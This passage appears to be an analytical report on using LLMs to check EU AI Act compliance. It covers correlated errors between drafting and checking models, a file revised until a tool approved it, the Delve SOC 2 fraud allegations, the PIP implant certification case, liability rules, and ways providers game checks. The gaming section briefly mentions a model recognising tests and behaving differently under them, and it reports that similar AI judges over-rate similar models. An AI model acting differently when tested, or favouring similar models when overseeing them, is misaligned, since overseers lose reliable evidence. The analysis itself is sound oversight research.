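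The most common case is probably one LLM judging documentation that another LLM drafted, since many compliance products sell drafting. The drafting LLM can include every element the reviewing LLM expects in a section on human oversight, because both learned those expectations from the same kind of text. An LLM also wrote the excerpts in AIReg-Bench, but Marino and colleagues had people set the right answers. Some builders of compliance tools try to avoid this problem. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues used drafting and judging models from different companies, because an evaluator can give higher ratings to models that resemble it.

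### Why a pass is worth less than it looks

The argument against relying on such checks has three premises:

1. A pass is evidence of compliance only if the checker would probably have failed a non-compliant system.
2. A checker that shares origins with a system, or with the AI that helped to build it, tends to miss the same faults.
3. AI checkers often share origins with what they check.

If all three are true, a pass is worth less than the checker's own error rate suggests.

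Premise 1 is a matter of probability. A tool that passes 90 per cent of compliant systems and 10 per cent of non-compliant ones is nine times as likely to pass a compliant system as a non-compliant one, so a pass is good evidence of compliance. If it passed 90 per cent of both, a pass would be no evidence of compliance.

How much premise 2 matters depends on how strongly the errors go together. Let p be the chance that the firm's own AI misses a given fault, q the chance that the compliance tool misses it, and r the correlation between the two misses. Then

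chance that both miss = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared blind spots. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the formula to study pairs of models that accept the same false claim. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the same idea to audits of AI agents.

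Suppose a firm's AI and the tool that checks its work each miss 10 per cent of faults. Out of 1,000 faults, the firm's AI leaves 100 in the system. The tool would catch 90 of these if the two AIs' errors were independent, but only 45 if the correlation between their errors were 0.5. In the second case, the tool's vendor could still truthfully say that it misses 10 per cent of faults, even though it misses 55 per cent of those this firm has left.

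In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 systems were non-compliant and 2.7 per cent of the tool's passes were false. If all 200 are non-compliant because of a fault that a similar AI missed, the tool passes 110 of them along with 720 compliant systems, so 13 per cent of its passes are false.

### How often language models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), is the largest study of shared mistakes. The researchers, a different team from the one behind Code-as-Auditor, compared the answers of 71 LLMs to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. In a second set with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with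 the same architecture agreed more. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

These percentages can't be used as r in the formula. They measure whether two models make the same mistake when both fail, while r measures whether they fail on the same questions. Here r is the relevant measure, because a compliance tool that returns only "pass" or "fail" can be wrong about a non-compliant system only by passing it.

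An experiment by Kim and colleagues is closer to the case of the CV ranker. They had 20 LLMs rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and measured how far each model's rating was from a person's rating of the same pair. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these gaps had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overestimates the models' shared error, because both gaps use the same person's rating, and any eccentricity in that rating counts as an error by both models.

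*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives a better estimate of r. Nine LLMs from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, but nine independent votes that agreed would almost certainly be right.

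These results fit premise 2, except that shared origins explain less than one would expect. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, a 2026 paper on pooling LLMs' answers, pairs of models with the same pre-training lineage agreed on errors 42.0 per cent of the time and pairs with different lineages 43.9 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues did find that errors were more correlated within model families (0.36) than across them (0.26) when they trained small classifiers to read true-or-false verdicts from the internal activity of 15 open models. Even so, the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9 per cent) than within them (9.8 per cent), and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher.

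The gain was small partly because these classifiers were wrong about one time in five, so chance alone accounted for roughly half of their shared errors. With more accurate checkers, correlation accounts for a larger share of those errors. The table applies the measured correlations to two AIs that each miss one fault in ten.

| Correlation of errors | Both miss | Caught by the tool, out of 100 faults that the firm's AI missed |
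|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 90 |
| 0.26 (different families, Gorbett and colleagues) | 3.3% | 67 |
| 0.36 (same family, Gorbett and colleagues) | 4.2% | 58 |
| 0.39 (average of nine judges, Kohli) | 4.5% | 55 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 10.0% | 0 |

On these figures, switching to another developer's model helps, but the check is still far from independent. Choosing models for their differences also helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models picked this way gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. On one set of hard exam questions, they gave 9.0 wrong answers per hundred, compared with 9.9 for the other groups. Changing the type of AI may not be enough either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLMs repeated nearly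 all the confident errors of one decision model, a judge with a different design.

Premise 2 therefore seems to be true of LLMs in general, rather than specifically of those with a particular ancestor. None of these studies measured r on technical documentation, so the numbers in the table are only a guide. The closest subject is law, covered in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

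Similarity also affects the scores that models give each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine LLMs mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. A judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a Llama model as 67 per cent correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher marks, even after controlling for accuracy. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If the trend continues, better models will miss fewer faults, but they will more often miss the same ones as each other.

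The evidence for premise 3 is thinner, because compliance vendors rarely publish which model they use and providers rarely publish which one helped to write their file. Only a few companies make the leading LLMs, so overlap must be common. It can also be hidden. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. The Act does not require anyone to disclose an overlap, and Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that Article 43 does not address whether the assessor's AI shares a model with the provider's. Their grading scheme treats an undisclosed model as a shared one, which seems a sensible rule for buyers too.

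### A file revised until the tool approved it

In *Simplifying software compliance*, Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) drafted, checked and revised technical documentation for two example systems from IBM's open-source libraries, one for credit approval and one for predicting medical costs. They wrote the drafts by hand from the existing tutorials and turned an early text of the Act into 65 yes-or-no questions about what such documentation must contain. A tool called DoXpert then found the paragraphs most relevant to each question, had GPT-4 answer from those paragraphs alone, and reported what was missing.

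With a plain prompt, ChatGPT-3.5 found practically nothing missing in either draft, although each lacked about half of the required information. When asked for evidence of a risk management system, it cited the model's interpretability and the reliability of its algorithm, neither of which shows that such a system exists.

DoXpert did much better. Its published precision and recall imply that, by the researchers' count, the two drafts together lacked 67 of 130 items, and that DoXpert wrongly accepted 19 of those. The researchers filled the gaps it reported and ran it again. The credit file grew from 10 pages to 21. Three legal experts then read the final versions, and a majority found 16 of the 130 items lacking. DoXpert had accepted 11 of those.

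The tool's miss rate thus rose from 28 per cent to 69 per cent. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since the researchers judged the first drafts and the lawyers judged the final ones, and 16 is a small sample. But one would expect a rise when the same tool guides the repairs and then checks them. Each round removes faults that the tool can detect, so a growing share of those left are faults that it can't.

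The exercise was still a success for the provider, because the share of missing items fell from about half to about an eighth. The tool's final approval was much less valuable. The chance that an item was missing was 12 per cent before the tool's second verdict was known, and 9 per cent if DoXpert then accepted the item. The firm behind the CV ranker could use a tool like this to improve its file, but would need another check to find out whether the file was now good enough.

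Like any document reviewer, DoXpert could assess only the file. When it reported that the credit file had no assessment of human oversight, the researchers added paragraphs describing several layers of oversight. The tool then returned "yes" without evidence that anyone had built them.

### Better checkers, fixed tests and human assessors

One objection is that checking is often easier than building. Writing a program that ranks CVs fairly is hard, while checking whether every training CV has a recorded source is easy, so a model that fails at the first task could still be reliable at the second. Goel and colleagues accept that oversight by AI has shown promise on tasks of this kind. The formula supports the objection up to a point, because two AIs can never both miss more faults than the better one misses alone, so if a checker misses only one fault in a thousand, its similarity to the builder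 hardly matters.

Gorbett and colleagues offer some evidence for putting accuracy first. Classifiers that read the models' internal activity accepted fewer false claims together than the models' written answers did (9.1 versus 13.3 per cent). Almost all the improvement came from higher accuracy, and the errors were no less correlated.

Accuracy is harder to achieve where the law requires judgement. If the firm never thought of testing for age bias, a checker has to identify the need for that test unprompted. This takes the insight the builder lacked, so checking is no easier than building. A modest gain in accuracy also helps less than one might hope. Halving the tool's miss rate from 10 to 5 per cent while the correlation stays at 0.5 reduces the share of faults that both miss only from 5.5 to 3.8 per cent.

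Another objection is that a check doesn't have to use machine learning. A script that counts how many women the ranker shortlisted has no training data, so it can't share a model's blind spot. The same is true of a proof checker, a program that tests each step of a formal proof against fixed rules. Circularity largely disappears when a requirement can be checked this way, which is a strong reason to use fixed tests for as much of an assessment as possible.

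Someone still has to decide what the test should check. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a fixed checker can read the same faulty data as the system it checks, and can share a mistaken specification with whoever configured that system. The danger grows if an LLM writes the test. The programs that GPT-5 wrote for Code-as-Auditor run identically every time, even if GPT-5 misread the law. A proof checker could confirm that a ranker meets a formal definition of fairness, but not that the law requires that definition.

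Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, show that AI coding agents given the same specification can make the same mistake. They gave agents the specification of a missile-launch program that researchers had given to human programmers in 1986. The agents produced 48 usable versions in three programming languages, and each version ran on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the agents had calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

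Running three versions and taking a majority vote still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting unusually bad versions. The worst single version failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three failed 419 times, so voting removed the individual blunders but not the shared one. The requirement for an "appropriate level of accuracy" is much vaguer than the definition of a smallest circle.

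The 1986 experiment is also the best support for the objection that human assessors are no more independent than models. Its 27 programmers, from two universities, worked without contact, yet their programs failed together far more often than chance predicts. Lawyers who assess AI systems attend similar courses and read the same commentaries. Shared instructions can also lead people and models to the same answers. In the study by Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues, Claude rated seven requirements as not specific to the system, and at least one expert had said the same of six of them. Claude and the experts may have been following an example in the written guideline they all received.

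People's errors do seem to overlap less than models' errors. Kohli converts correlation into "effective votes", the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the panel. His nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 votes on three datasets, and human annotators between 4.0 and 5.8. But this comparison favours the people, because his answer key was the majority view of 100 people and so counted a mistake that most people make as correct. Forecasting avoids this problem because forecasts can be checked against events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range between human forecasters.

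A human assessor is therefore a partial remedy, useful mainly because people tend to make different mistakes from LLMs. This advantage shrinks if the assessor starts from the LLM's draft or asks another LLM what to look for.

### Who checks the checker?

A firm that doubts its compliance tool could buy a second tool to check the first. But the second tool might also be wrong, so it would need a third, and so on with no natural end. This is the regress problem. It applies to human inspection too, but LLMs make it cheap to add another layer and tempting to think that enough layers will solve the problem.

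Adding more judges helps less when they are correlated. If every pair of n judges has the same correlation r, together they are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. With Kohli's figure of 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 votes, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.6. Asking the same model again adds less than asking a different one. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in small models' rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models.

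A regress ends when it reaches something that doesn't need the same kind of assurance. The simplest example is a calculation that anyone can repeat. If the firm hands over its 5,000 test applications and the ranker's output, an assessor can recount the women on the shortlist in an afternoon and settle any disagreement about the result. A small fixed program can also end the regress if people can read all of it.

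Evidence from outside the file also breaks the circle. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a 2026 study, tested LLM judges with and without the source document behind the text they were judging. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The judges scored at most 0.587 without the document and at least 0.775 with it. A compliance tool that reads only the CV ranker's documentation is like a judge without the source. Letting it compare the file with the test logs and the code would bring it closer to a judge with the source.

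Cases where people have settled the right answer without the tool's help can also break the circle, because they give the tool an error rate that doesn't depend on its own opinion. Even these need care. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), a paper on one AI auditor, gives four replies to the charge that its measures merely formalise the audit model's preferences. Three compare results that models produced. Only the fourth uses evidence from outside the models, by comparing the audit model's classifications with those of people who worked without it. It reports a correlation of 0.66, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

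People can also reveal that a safeguard doesn't measure what its designers intended. In the tool that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues tested, Claude acts as a gate that can reject the whole batch of requirements drafted for an article of the Act. It rejected three of the 14 batches in the sample. When the experts rated nine requirements from the rejected batches, a majority found every one good on every criterion. Claude also rated all nine correct and complete when it judged them one at a time under the experts' instructions. Without the experts, a user might have taken the gate's strictness for rigour.

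The law ends the regress by naming someone, either a notified body or the person who signs the declaration of conformity. For any audit that uses AI, Ghanem and Al-Bander likewise require a named person to issue the opinion and to have the authority to withhold it. A signature settles who is responsible if the CV ranker turns out to be non-compliant, but it makes the verdict more likely to be true only if the signer has looked at evidence that the models did not produce.

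## Who produces the evidence, who pays, and who answers for a wrong pass

Evidence that no model produced can still come from someone who profits from a pass. The firm behind the CV ranker could buy a compliance tool that shares no model, data or benchmark with anything the firm has used. The check would be technically independent, but if the seller advertises that its customers always pass, it loses business whenever the tool reports a serious fault. Few customers will complain that the tool is too lenient. A notified body can have the opposite problem. It may have no stake in the result but use an LLM that misses the same faults as the one that drafted the file.

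### What auditors and accreditors mean by independence

For auditors, independence means freedom from interests and relationships that could bias their judgement, or that would make an informed outsider suspect bias. The rules for American accountants come from their professional body, the AICPA, and Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* applies them to accountants who work with sellers of compliance software. An accountant who gets most clients through one seller has a financial reason to please it. The seller may also pressure the accountant to set aside their own judgement, for example by fixing a deadline or joining discussions with the client. If the seller bundles the examination with its software and controls the fee, the accountant's independence may be impaired. Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, warned in 2023 of a "self-review threat" when the examination rests on information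 that the seller's tool generated.

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard accreditors use to assess the competence of bodies that certify management systems, a client's payment counts as a potential threat to the certifier's impartiality. The standard allows the payment, since nobody else is likely to pay, but bans the certifier from also selling management-system consultancy. The AI Act similarly bars notified bodies from helping to design the systems they assess, advising on them, or having an economic interest in them.

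Under internal control, the provider assesses itself, so the Act's independence rules do not apply. A tool seller could therefore write the CV ranker's file, assess it and earn a bonus if the firm signs.

### What Delve sold

Two former MIT students, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, founded Delve in 2023. Its investors valued it at $300 million. The company sold automated compliance with the security frameworks SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and with two privacy laws, the American health-data law HIPAA and the EU's GDPR. The same arrangement would work equally well for AI Act assessments, which Delve did not sell.

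A SOC 2 report is a licensed accountant's opinion on whether a company's controls over its customers' data are well designed and, in the "Type II" version, whether they worked over a period of time. It is not a certification, as the Journal of Accountancy has reminded its readers, though customers treat it as one. Software sellers that are not accounting firms cannot issue the opinion, so some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, to do it, according to the journal's article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. The article, published in February 2026 before the public accusations against Delve, quotes an auditor who complained of template reports. "You can compare any five of their reports", he said, and only the client's logo differs.

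### The allegations

In December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's customers to say that their draft audit reports were fraudulent and that a spreadsheet linking to them was open to the public. In March 2026, a customer using a pseudonym published *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), a long analysis of the leaked files. It accuses the company of writing the auditors' conclusions itself and sending customers to firms that signed without checking.

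DeepDelver found the same clumsy sentence about security software in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, in the section that is supposed to describe the individual company. The most quoted version of this finding, that the 493 reports were nearly identical, overstates it. One shared sentence is weak evidence of fraud, because companies often use standard wording for standard controls.

In the test results, all 259 Type II reports stated that the company had reported no security incident, made no significant change of key staff and lost no customer during the period, so the auditor could not test the related controls. The sentence on incidents was missing the same verb in every report. If each company had only a 1 per cent chance of a significant staff change in those months, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be about 7 per cent. At a 5 per cent chance each, it would be less than one in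 500,000. Those sentences almost certainly did not come from separate examinations of 259 companies.

Some drafts belonged to customers who had not yet supplied a signature, a description of their company or a network diagram. According to DeepDelver, these drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion.

DeepDelver also describes the customer's side. The platform offered ready-made board minutes, a risk assessment with ten default risks and three prepared "security incidents" for a simulation, and a customer could accept each with a click. Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2. When the customer turned to a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack by specialists). The customer then got an automated scan instead of that test. DeepDelver admits that their own company adopted policies it knew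 were inaccurate, used them to win business and kept quiet.

### Delve's replies

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied the accusations the same month. Kaushik later wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that someone had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it for a smear campaign. He also wrote that the company had grown fast and "fell short" of its own standard. The table separates the claims from what neither side disputes.

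| Allegation | Delve's reply | Not in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance | Independent, licensed auditors test the controls and alone issue final reports | Customers received a draft report before the auditor issued the final one |
| Reports were copies of one template | Standard frameworks lead to similar wording, and the auditors supplied the templates | The reports share much of their text |
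| Delve supplied invented board minutes and other false evidence | The documents were starting points that customers had to review and finalise | Delve supplied templates for board minutes, policies and risk assessments |
| The auditors signed without checking | They were established, accredited firms that other platforms also use | Delve later said it was removing firms that did not meet its standards |
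| The product contained little automation | It had more than 120 integrations and 600 automated tests | Its AI answered about 70 per cent of one customer's security questionnaire |

Even if Kaushik's account of a theft is correct, it does not make the spreadsheet less authentic, and he himself calls it "our audit tracking spreadsheet". The better defence is that the leaked reports were drafts. An auditor who received a draft saying that no customer had left could have checked, found that three had, and corrected it. Only the auditors' working papers or a comparison of drafts with final reports would show whether auditors did this. Delve says the draft comes before the auditor's independent tests, which does not explain why a draft would contain test results.

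### What courts, investors and auditors did

Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, MIT's student newspaper The Tech reported in *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Kocalar described the split as "parting ways". Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* quotes an internal message from Y Combinator's chief executive saying the accelerator asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down, but that page also advertises a competing compliance platform.

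Inc. reported that three well-known Delve customers, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, were moving to competitors. Delve offered all active customers free re-audits and penetration tests, and said it had halted any automation that interacted with audits. Scape, another customer, stated in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed and worked independently of Delve. Scape may well be right, since a company can be secure even if nobody competent checked it, but without that check its compliance report gives outsiders no reason to believe it is secure.

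In March 2026, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library whose maker had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 credentials through Delve. Mercor, a recruitment company that supplies experts to AI developers, was among the victims and faced several class actions. According to ComplianceHub, one of these, filed in a federal court in Texas, also names Delve and LiteLLM's maker as defendants. The complaint alleges at least 494 fabricated reports, which is the total number of SOC 2 files in the leak. No court had found any defendant liable when ComplianceHub described the case in April 2026.

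The plaintiffs will have to connect the report to the harm. Mercor was not a Delve customer, and the attackers got in by stealing the credentials used to publish the LiteLLM library. Even an honest auditor might have given the library's maker a clean report a month earlier. The case may test whether people at the far end of a supply chain can hold a compliance vendor responsible for a report they never saw.

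The AICPA acted against the general practice without naming Delve. Its ethics staff published guidance on business arrangements with software sellers in April, and its peer-review programme, in which accountants inspect each other's firms, issued an alert in May. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that looking at one report is often not enough. If a firm's timetables seem unreasonable, reviewers may compare several engagements, often about five. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across them suggest that the firm did not meet professional standards. A reviewer can find this pattern without knowing about the clients' security, and a market surveillance authority could look for it in the files of several providers that use the same compliance tool.

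### A fault in the evidence, with or without AI

If DeepDelver's account is right, better AI would not have prevented the false passes. The post reports that Delve's chatbot rated the evidence insufficient more than half the time, which was apparently a sounder judgement than the one in the final report. The questionnaire tool's answers to potential clients stated that the company had undergone a 200-hour penetration test, because this was in the company's policies. The tool had read the policies correctly, but they were false, so a more accurate model would have given the same answer.

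DeepDelver also says staff told customers that no Delve customer had ever failed an audit. If none had, the audits were very weak evidence unless every customer was compliant.

Automation still matters to the case because it makes bad evidence easy to produce in bulk. One person can write a set of board minutes that hundreds of companies can adopt in an afternoon, whereas a dishonest consultant would have had to invent evidence for each client. The speed Delve advertised also gave competing auditors a reason to hurry.

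But automation can improve evidence too. Evidence that software reads directly from a company's system settings is harder to fabricate than screenshots taken by employees, and one of DeepDelver's complaints is that Delve relied too much on screenshots. The case doesn't show how often compliance software in general issues false passes, because it concerns one company and the main allegations remain unproven.

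### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, was wrongly certified without any AI being involved. Under the EU's medical-device rules of the time, PIP needed a notified body to approve its quality system, and it chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. For years, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, and the company collapsed. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants, and a French court later sent the founder to prison for fraud.

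TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. During that period it did not inspect the company's business records or order tests of the implants. PIP hid the industrial silicone from the inspectors, so TÜV Rheinland has maintained that it was also a victim of the fraud.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed on medical advice, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 because PIP was insolvent. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not buying the approved silicone. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body.

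In February 2017, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-219/15 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. If it had evidence that a device might not comply, however, it had to take all necessary steps to find out. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect the final users, but left the conditions for compensation to national law. The German court then dismissed Schmitt's claim because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duties. But in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

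The judgment's weak point is that it requires an investigation only once there is evidence of a problem, which does little if the usual procedure avoids the places where evidence would turn up. TÜV Rheinland checked documents that PIP had prepared, on dates that PIP knew. A compliance tool that reads only the CV firm's file is in much the same position, and it also cannot notice a nervous employee or a locked storeroom. But a program that compared PIP's purchases of medical silicone with the number of implants it sold could have found the discrepancy, if PIP had not also falsified those records.

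EU medical-device law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced audits at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but does not mention unannounced visits. A provider of face-recognition software that knows the date of an audit could prepare for it much as PIP did.

### Who is liable when the pass is wrong

Suppose a compliance tool passes the CV ranker, the head of product signs the declaration of conformity, and an authority later finds that the ranker marks down applicants over fifty in breach of the Act. The provider answers to the authority, whatever software it used. The maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties under the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies, so the forty-person firm would pay at most €150,000 if its turnover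 were €5 million.

Firms can be fined separately for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from a notified body or a national authority. The limit is €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover, again whichever is lower for a small firm, which would be €50,000 here. The text does not require an intention to deceive, but authorities must consider whether the firm acted intentionally or negligently when they set the amount. If an LLM invented a bias test and the firm sent the file to an authority without reading it, the firm could be fined and would probably find it hard to argue that it had not been negligent.

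*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, similarly concludes that in the American case, the companies that relied on the credentials may be liable if those credentials were flawed.

### The new Product Liability Directive

People harmed by a product can separately claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. The manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.

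An AI system that ranks emergency calls might put a man with a heart attack at the back of the queue. If he died waiting, his family could probably rely on this presumption by showing that the system breached the Act's accuracy requirement. A "compliant" verdict from a tool would not give the manufacturer a defence, and the tool's report might even help the family if it listed a warning that the manufacturer had ignored.

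The Directive helps the CV ranker's rejected applicants much less. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Under its recitals, discrimination and purely economic loss do not trigger liability by themselves. A rejected applicant over fifty would normally have to bring a claim under national discrimination law, usually against the employer. The Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

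### The notified body and the tool's seller

Notified bodies are not manufacturers, so the Product Liability Directive does not make them liable for the products they approve. Patients and other users have to rely on national law, which produced uneven results in the PIP cases. The AI Act requires a notified body to carry liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability, and allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover for breaches of its main duties. A notified body remains fully responsible for any part of an assessment it subcontracts. Insurance matters because claimants most need to recover money from the certifier when the manufacturer has none left, as Schmitt found with PIP.

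The seller of a compliance tool has the least legal exposure. The Act contains no fine aimed at the seller for a wrong verdict, because the seller is neither the CV ranker's provider nor a notified body. The firm can sue for breach of contract, but sellers generally draft their terms to prevent this, and many add disclaimers like those of Microsoft and AWS.

A disclaimer that describes what the tool can do is honest, but one that withdraws the sales page's promise of full compliance is harder to defend. Courts in many countries also refuse to enforce a clause that protects a seller from its own deliberate wrongdoing, so a disclaimer would offer little protection to a seller that knowingly supplied false evidence. Accountants already work under a stricter rule. Sean Linton, who chairs an AICPA working group on SOC 2, told the Journal of Accountancy that an accountant can be liable for false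 claims that a third party makes on their behalf.

An injured person might argue that the compliance tool is itself a defective product, since it is software. The seller would reply that the fault lay in the verdict, which is information and therefore not a product under the Directive's recitals, and that the manufacturer chose to rely on the verdict. Such a claim looks difficult to win, though no court has yet decided one under the new Directive.

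These rules affect how strict a seller wants its tool to be. As an invented example, suppose a tool costs €6,000 a year and the contract caps the seller's liability at one year's fee. If one customer in five leaves after a "fail", each fail costs the seller an average of €1,200 in the next year's revenue. If one false pass in a hundred leads to a successful claim, each false pass costs it an average of €60. With figures like these, an honest seller will hear far more about false alarms than about false passes, and will tend to correct the false alarms. A reputation for catching faults could offset this, but only if customers can see how many faults the tool misses.

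Before buying, the CV firm could ask the seller to accept liability for a false pass above the usual cap, even for a higher fee. Few sellers would agree to cover every error, and some errors will come from the firm's own evidence. A seller that refuses any extra cover may have good legal reasons, but the firm would then be taking a €150,000 risk on a miss rate for which the seller won't accept even €6,001 of liability.

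## How a system or its provider can game the check

Some customers would want a false pass even if the tool's seller accepted full liability for it. Gaming means changing the input, the scope or the behaviour under test to get a pass without becoming compliant. A low miss rate on ordinary files offers little protection, because a provider that games a tool looks for the cases the tool gets wrong.

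A provider can manipulate the scope of the rule, the choice of test, the wording of the file, or the system's behaviour during the test. The table uses the CV ranker as its example.

| What changes | Who can do it | What it costs | Can an honest firm do it by accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The provider, or the employer that uses the ranker | A different answer on a form, or a lawyer's memo | Yes, by misreading a definition |
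| Metric, data or test run | The provider, its auditor or the tool's seller | A few more test runs | Yes, by stopping when a result looks right |
| Wording of the file | Whoever writes it | Minutes with an LLM | Yes, by copying what the tool suggests |
| Behaviour under test | The developers of the ranker or of a model inside it | Engineering work and a risk of prosecution, or nothing if the model does it unprompted | Only if the ranker runs on a model that can recognise tests |

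### Arguing that the rule does not apply

New York City has let employers judge whether its rules on hiring software apply to them. *Local Law 144 of 2021*, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

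The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the CV ranker shortlists 80 men and 30 women. The selection rates are 40 and 30 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. If a tool only scores applicants, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the sample median. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies if it publishes that ratio.

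The city's final rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the ranker's score 40 per cent of the weight, a recruiter's rating 35 and a skills test 25 is covered. If it changes the weights to 40, 40 and 20, it is no longer covered, even though the ranker is the same and applicants would hardly notice the difference.

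For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can't tell how many of the rest were breaking it, because an employer without a report may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that it is out of scope. The researchers call this "null compliance". Some employers announced that they did not rely solely on automated tools, apparently in the mistaken belief that this exempted them. That could be evasion or an honest misreading, and outsiders can't tell which.

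Later evidence suggests that the city did not check compliance closely. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, summarises an audit that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. Enforcement depended on complaints, yet 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

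The AI Act handles one version of this better because providers that use the exemption for Annex III systems without significant risk have to register, which gives authorities a list of claims to check. Authorities have no such list of firms that decided their product was not an AI system, or that a new version was only a minor change. Compliance tools make it easier to reach a favorable classification, since a user who gets "high-risk" from a free questionnaire can go back and change one answer. Many will do that out of curiosity about which answer mattered, and then keep the result they prefer.

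### Choosing the test that passes

The clearest evidence of selective testing comes from Chatbot Arena, a popularity ranking that shows users answers from two anonymous LLMs, asks which is better, and turns millions of these votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers had tested many versions privately and published only the one they chose. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4.

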